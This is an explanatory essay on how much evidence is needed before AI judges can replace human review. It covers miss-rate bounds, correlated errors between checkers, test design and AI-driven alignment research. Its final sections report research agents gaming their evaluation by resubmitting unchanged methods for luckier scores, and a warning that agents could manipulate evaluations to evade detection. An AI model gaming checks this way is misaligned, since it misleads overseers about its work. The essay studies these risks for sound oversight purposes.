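A judge that is more accurate than the model can save more. If it makes a tenth as many mistakes, the limit rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20. Such a judge may be realistic when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. The mathematics also applies to human graders, so people who are less accurate than the model they grade cannot replace reliable labels.

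These limits apply to estimates of a model's overall accuracy. A less accurate judge can still catch mistakes in individual outputs and may be well worth having. But to remove human review safely, an organisation needs to estimate how many mistakes will remain, and the judge can't supply most of the evidence for that estimate.

### What unlabelled verdicts cannot show

The problem is worse without any labels showing which answers are correct. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and reports 90% confidence in each answer. Whether 900 or 500 of them are right, the answers and confidence scores could look the same, so a method that uses only those must give the same estimate in both cases. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) uses this argument to prove that self-evaluation without labels cannot guarantee a useful estimate of a model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and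 its accuracy. Asking a different model to judge the answers does not remove the problem.

This is a worst-case result. In Wang's tests, models were more often right when they were more confident, but their confidence poorly predicted the size of the calibration error. Contradictions between answers can also expose some shared errors without labels, though they give only a lower bound on those errors. A judge that did well on similar past work may give a good estimate, but the evidence for trusting it comes from the labels in that work.

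A fixed program can check whether a firm kept its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure was adequate. An organisation that gives such a program as many rules as possible, to avoid relying on judgement, still needs someone to judge first which rules the program can check. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models to sort 832 conditions in this way. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often disagreed on conditions from financial guidance and the EU's AI Act.

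On 73 conditions for an AI agent that handles credit, all four models tended to make the same mistake of treating matters of judgement as checkable. When they unanimously called one of these conditions checkable, they were right 83% of the time, compared with 97% for the regulations. One condition was that the agent must not record a customer's consent without having it. Because the agent writes that record itself, what looks like a simple lookup would only confirm the agent's own account.

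Rhodes also tried accepting a program's check if its verdicts matched those of another AI judge. Checks that matched the judge closely at first also matched it on new cases, but they were not consistently more likely to involve a condition that a program could settle. A check that closely matches the judge can also reproduce its mistakes. Rhodes's labels for the regulations came from a language model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

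Human labels can share the biases of the AI judges they are used to test. If both the labelers and the judges prefer long, confident answers, the judges will look more accurate than they are. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, gives a formula for measuring this overlap with at least two judges and two sets of reference labels. It assumes that the judges share a single bias, that each set of labels may contain some of the same bias, and that all other errors are independent. Both real panels that Sunkavalli tested, one of people and one of models from six providers, failed a preliminary test of these assumptions, so the formula has not yet been validly applied to real data. Labels that don't depend on opinion, such as a measurement or a later diagnosis, are safer where they are available.

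### The rule of three

The number of labels needed depends on how rare the mistakes are supposed to be. Suppose a checker examines n outputs that are known to be wrong and catches all of them. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 wrong outputs without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1 in 1,000.

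*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains what such a bound means. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a clean run this long would happen at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95%.

A test can allow some misses if it is longer:

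| Misses in the test | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Bad cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.75/n | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |

Only bad cases count towards these totals. If 1 in 100 of the producer's outputs is wrong, collecting 3,000 natural mistakes takes about 300,000 outputs, and someone has to find those mistakes without relying on the checker being tested.

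These numbers are much larger than those in some tests for replacing people who label data. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lets a model replace human annotators if it does well enough against at least half of them, with an allowance for the higher cost of human work. *AltRA-Test* (2026) replaces one person's labels with a model's and tests whether the group still agrees about as well as before. About 100 items are often enough. This may be reasonable for routine labelling, but 100 bad cases without a miss would show only that the miss rate is below about 3%. A mistake the model shares with most of the annotators would also count in its favour, because it increases agreement.

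### Two checkers that each miss one case in 1,000

A second checker reduces missed cases far less when its errors are correlated with the first checker's. If two checkers each miss 1 bad case in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 in a million. By the shared-error formula, an error correlation of just 0.1 raises that rate about a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000.

When misses are rare, the rate at which two checkers both miss a bad case is roughly the miss rate of one checker times the correlation between their misses. If each checker misses 1 bad case in 1,000 and the correlation is 0.4, which is typical of the AI judges in Kohli's panel, both would miss about 1 bad case in 2,500. The second checker would then catch only 60% of the cases the first one missed. The correlation would have to be about 0.001 or less to keep the rate of joint misses below two in a million.

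A modest test can't show that the correlation is this low. Suppose a team runs both checkers on 10,000 bad cases. At a correlation of 0.1, the team should expect about one joint miss and has a 36% chance of seeing none. If it saw none, it might conclude that the errors were independent and claim a joint miss rate of one in a million, but the rule of three would support only a rate below about 1 in 3,300. To show the lower rate directly, the team would need about 3 million known-bad cases without a joint miss.

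In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) made the same argument about separately written programs. In their example, each of three programs fails about once in 100,000 hours, and at least two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. If testers then assumed that the programs fail independently, they would judge the three-program system to be about 300 times more reliable than it is.

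### Reliability too high to test

Butler and Finelli wrote about life-critical systems such as aircraft controls, for which regulators and engineers often want a failure probability of about one in a billion. If that probability applies to a ten-hour flight, the system must average about 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

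Such strict targets can make sense for widely used systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years, even if such failures occurred only once per billion hours. The same reasoning applies to an AI checker used in millions of medical decisions, where a tiny error rate could still harm many people.

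Past success also supports weaker predictions than people might expect. In Littlewood and Strigini's model, if an observer knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%.

Speeding up the tests helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure falls from over a million years to 16 days. An AI checker can also process old cases much faster than new ones arrive. But someone has to supply the right verdict on each case, which may take far longer than running the checker. Littlewood and Strigini write in a 2011 follow-up article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*,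 that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that this made it more important to ask whether the oracle, which judges if each output is correct, could be trusted.

### What earlier evidence can add

People usually know something about a checker before testing it, such as a proof about part of it or experience with similar products. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to count this evidence without assuming more than the assessor knows. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The method then considers every set of detailed beliefs that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

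Suppose an assessor has some confidence, before testing, that a checker never misses a certain kind of error. The most pessimistic assumption is that, if this is wrong, the miss rate is only just above the permitted limit, because that is the hardest case to detect. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this gives:

| Confidence before testing that the checker never misses | Bad cases without a miss needed for 95% confidence |
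|---|---|
| 10% | about 5,100 |
| 50% | about 2,900 |
| 80% | about 1,600 |
| 90% | about 750 |
| 95% | none |

Strong earlier evidence can therefore greatly shorten a test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about driverless cars, for which fairly high prior confidence could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level. In the last row, however, the whole claim depends on the earlier belief. A formal proof might justify that much confidence in a small proof checker, but it would be hard to justify the same confidence in an AI judge already known to make mistakes.

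A developer's good record adds less evidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's simplest model, if a development method has succeeded in all n previous uses, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts give about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product falls short. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that nobody has a good measure of how similar a new program is to the old ones.

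The calculations above treat every test as new evidence, but 3,000 variations on one mistake may provide little more evidence than a single example. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for tests whose results are related, and finds that seeing some failures can bring confidence in a reliability claim closer to certainty. This is because a run with no failures could mean either that the program is reliable or that the tests were all alike, while occasional scattered failures are evidence that the tests vary.

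The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the idea that they had set a fixed limit. An organisation can also arrange its work so that no single check has to be nearly perfect, for example by adding a separate safety mechanism or making actions reversible.

### A test that could justify removal

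A few hundred cases containing errors may be enough if the checker only has to match the current reviewers. Suppose the reviewers miss 10% of errors and the checker misses 15 of 300. The 95% upper bound on the checker's miss rate is then under 8%, which is good enough if the cases are representative and the errors people catch are no more harmful than those the checker catches.

The test should begin with a written definition of a serious error and a maximum acceptable miss rate. The checker and the human reviewers would then judge the same outputs separately, without seeing each other's verdicts or knowing which outputs contain planted errors. Experts with more time and better information would label the outputs, also without seeing the verdicts. Where later outcomes are known, they should replace the experts' labels.

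Planted errors can provide enough bad cases, including rare kinds. But the test also needs the producer's own errors, which may be harder for the checker to find. To include the errors that everyone missed, the experts would have to examine a random sample of outputs that both the checker and the reviewers had accepted.

Joint misses matter because they determine what the organisation loses by removing people. Here is an invented result for 10,000 bad cases:

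| | Person catches it | Person misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catches it | 8,850 | 950 | 9,800 |
| AI misses it | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The AI misses 2% of the errors and the person misses 10%. If a person is the only check today, replacing that person with the AI would reduce the errors that get through from 1,000 to 200. But if both checks are in place, 50 errors get through, and removing the person would raise this to 200. The person is then worth keeping on safety grounds, even though the AI misses a fifth as many errors as the person does.

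This blinded comparison shows what people could contribute under good conditions. In ordinary work, they may see the AI's verdict first and catch far fewer than 150 of its misses. To measure what it would lose by removing human review, the organisation should have a separate group of reviewers work as they do now. It should compare false alarms as well as misses. Where possible, it should randomly assign cases to the old and new systems and set the acceptable difference in advance, as the Swedish mammography trial did.

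An overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness. If a rare disease accounts for 1% of bad cases, a test with 3,000 bad cases includes only about 30 involving that disease. Catching all 30 would show only that the miss rate for the disease is below about 10%. To support the same claim about each of 20 conditions as about all cases together, the test would need 3,000 bad cases per condition, or 60,000 in total. The organisation should also reserve test cases from places, document formats or recent events that are new to both the producer and the checker. If it can't collect enough cases of some kind, it can keep human review for that kind and remove it elsewhere.

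The team must also decide in advance when the test ends. A checker with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of catching all 3,000 bad cases in a test. If the team restarts the test with fresh cases after each failure, up to 20 attempts, the chance that the checker passes at least once rises to 64%. A better rule might allow up to two misses in 6,300 cases and count every attempt. A checker that misses 1 in 10,000 would pass this longer test 97% of the time, compared with 74% for the 3,000-case test that allows no misses.

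Once the checker passes, it should replace human review gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach for driverless cars: early use is restricted to limit the risk, and safe operation provides evidence for wider use. People would continue to examine a random sample of accepted outputs. With 300 audits a month, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad output within a month if the share of bad outputs rose to 1%. If the share were 1 in 10,000, they would expect to find one about every three years. Random audits can therefore catch a sharp decline but can't confirm a very low error rate, so the organisation should also keep testing the checker with planted errors.

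### When the evidence expires

A test result applies to a particular producer, checker and range of inputs. A new version of either model can change which errors they share, even if both become more accurate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes methods for reusing evidence about the old version if there is good reason to believe that the new one is an improvement. That belief needs its own support, such as a repeat of part of the original test.

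The inputs can also change while the software stays the same, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a government rewrites its tax rules. Wang proposes estimating how long a test result stays useful by dividing the error people can tolerate by how fast the system drifts. If a team can accept a change of 2 percentage points and the error rate shifts by half a point each month, the result stays useful for about four months. By Wang's estimates, the period ranges from months in medical AI to hours in financial trading. A sudden change could invalidate the result at once.

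Training a producer to satisfy the checker also weakens the old evidence, because the errors that remain are increasingly those the checker misses.

### When an error may come to light too late

If the harm is limited, random audits and later outcomes can reveal that removing human review was a mistake in time to correct it. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, may not offer that chance. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if a company uses AI agents to study whether its next model is safe to release, an overly optimistic assessment could lead it to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

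In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. For example, physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and new theory forced them to give up the idea. But researchers should not wait for a powerful AI system to cause harm before correcting a safety assessment, so they have to infer how the system will behave from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models.

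Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine this evidence. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in 10 million. But if they all relied on an assumption with a 5% chance of being false, and its failure would undermine every paper, the chance would be at least 5%. The overall assessment can therefore be far too confident even if no individual paper contains a mistake. AI agents may make this worse, because copies of one model share training and can produce more papers than people have time to compare.

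The case for automation is stronger when researchers can measure the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten known problems in small models, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and saw the models' scores on several benchmarks. For every problem, their leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains generally held in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

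The study also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could test about 150 methods and keep the best one, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. But it shows that agents can search for solutions at a scale people can't match, for about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

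People still decided what counted as success for these agents by choosing the problems and benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed suspicious records and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Because the same model also did the research, it may have missed some cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate the evaluation, and that agents have no benchmark to work on when a problem is new or very rare.

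The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to problems that researchers can already measure, and cite Bowkis and colleagues on why the results may not extend to other problems. The safety of automation therefore depends on how much of alignment research is measurable, and on who decides that a good score means a model is safe. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 until it scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The same audit guided the search for improvements, so the score is weaker evidence than a result on an unseen test would be.

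Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test AI researchers and their checkers on harder judgements. One is to use questions that experts can answer but the human reviewers in the experiment can't. Another is to give agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. A third is to have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. Such tests would supply the labels that real safety assessments lack, and could show that a checker is too unreliable to use.

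A good result would be harder to interpret, because it would come from problems that people can already solve and models they can already evaluate. The next model might fail in a way that neither the test nor the checker covers. Keeping a human reviewer doesn't solve this problem, since Bowkis and colleagues expect people to misjudge the same difficult questions. If neither people nor AI systems can show that their assessments are reliable enough, a company can still delay the release or restrict what the model can do.
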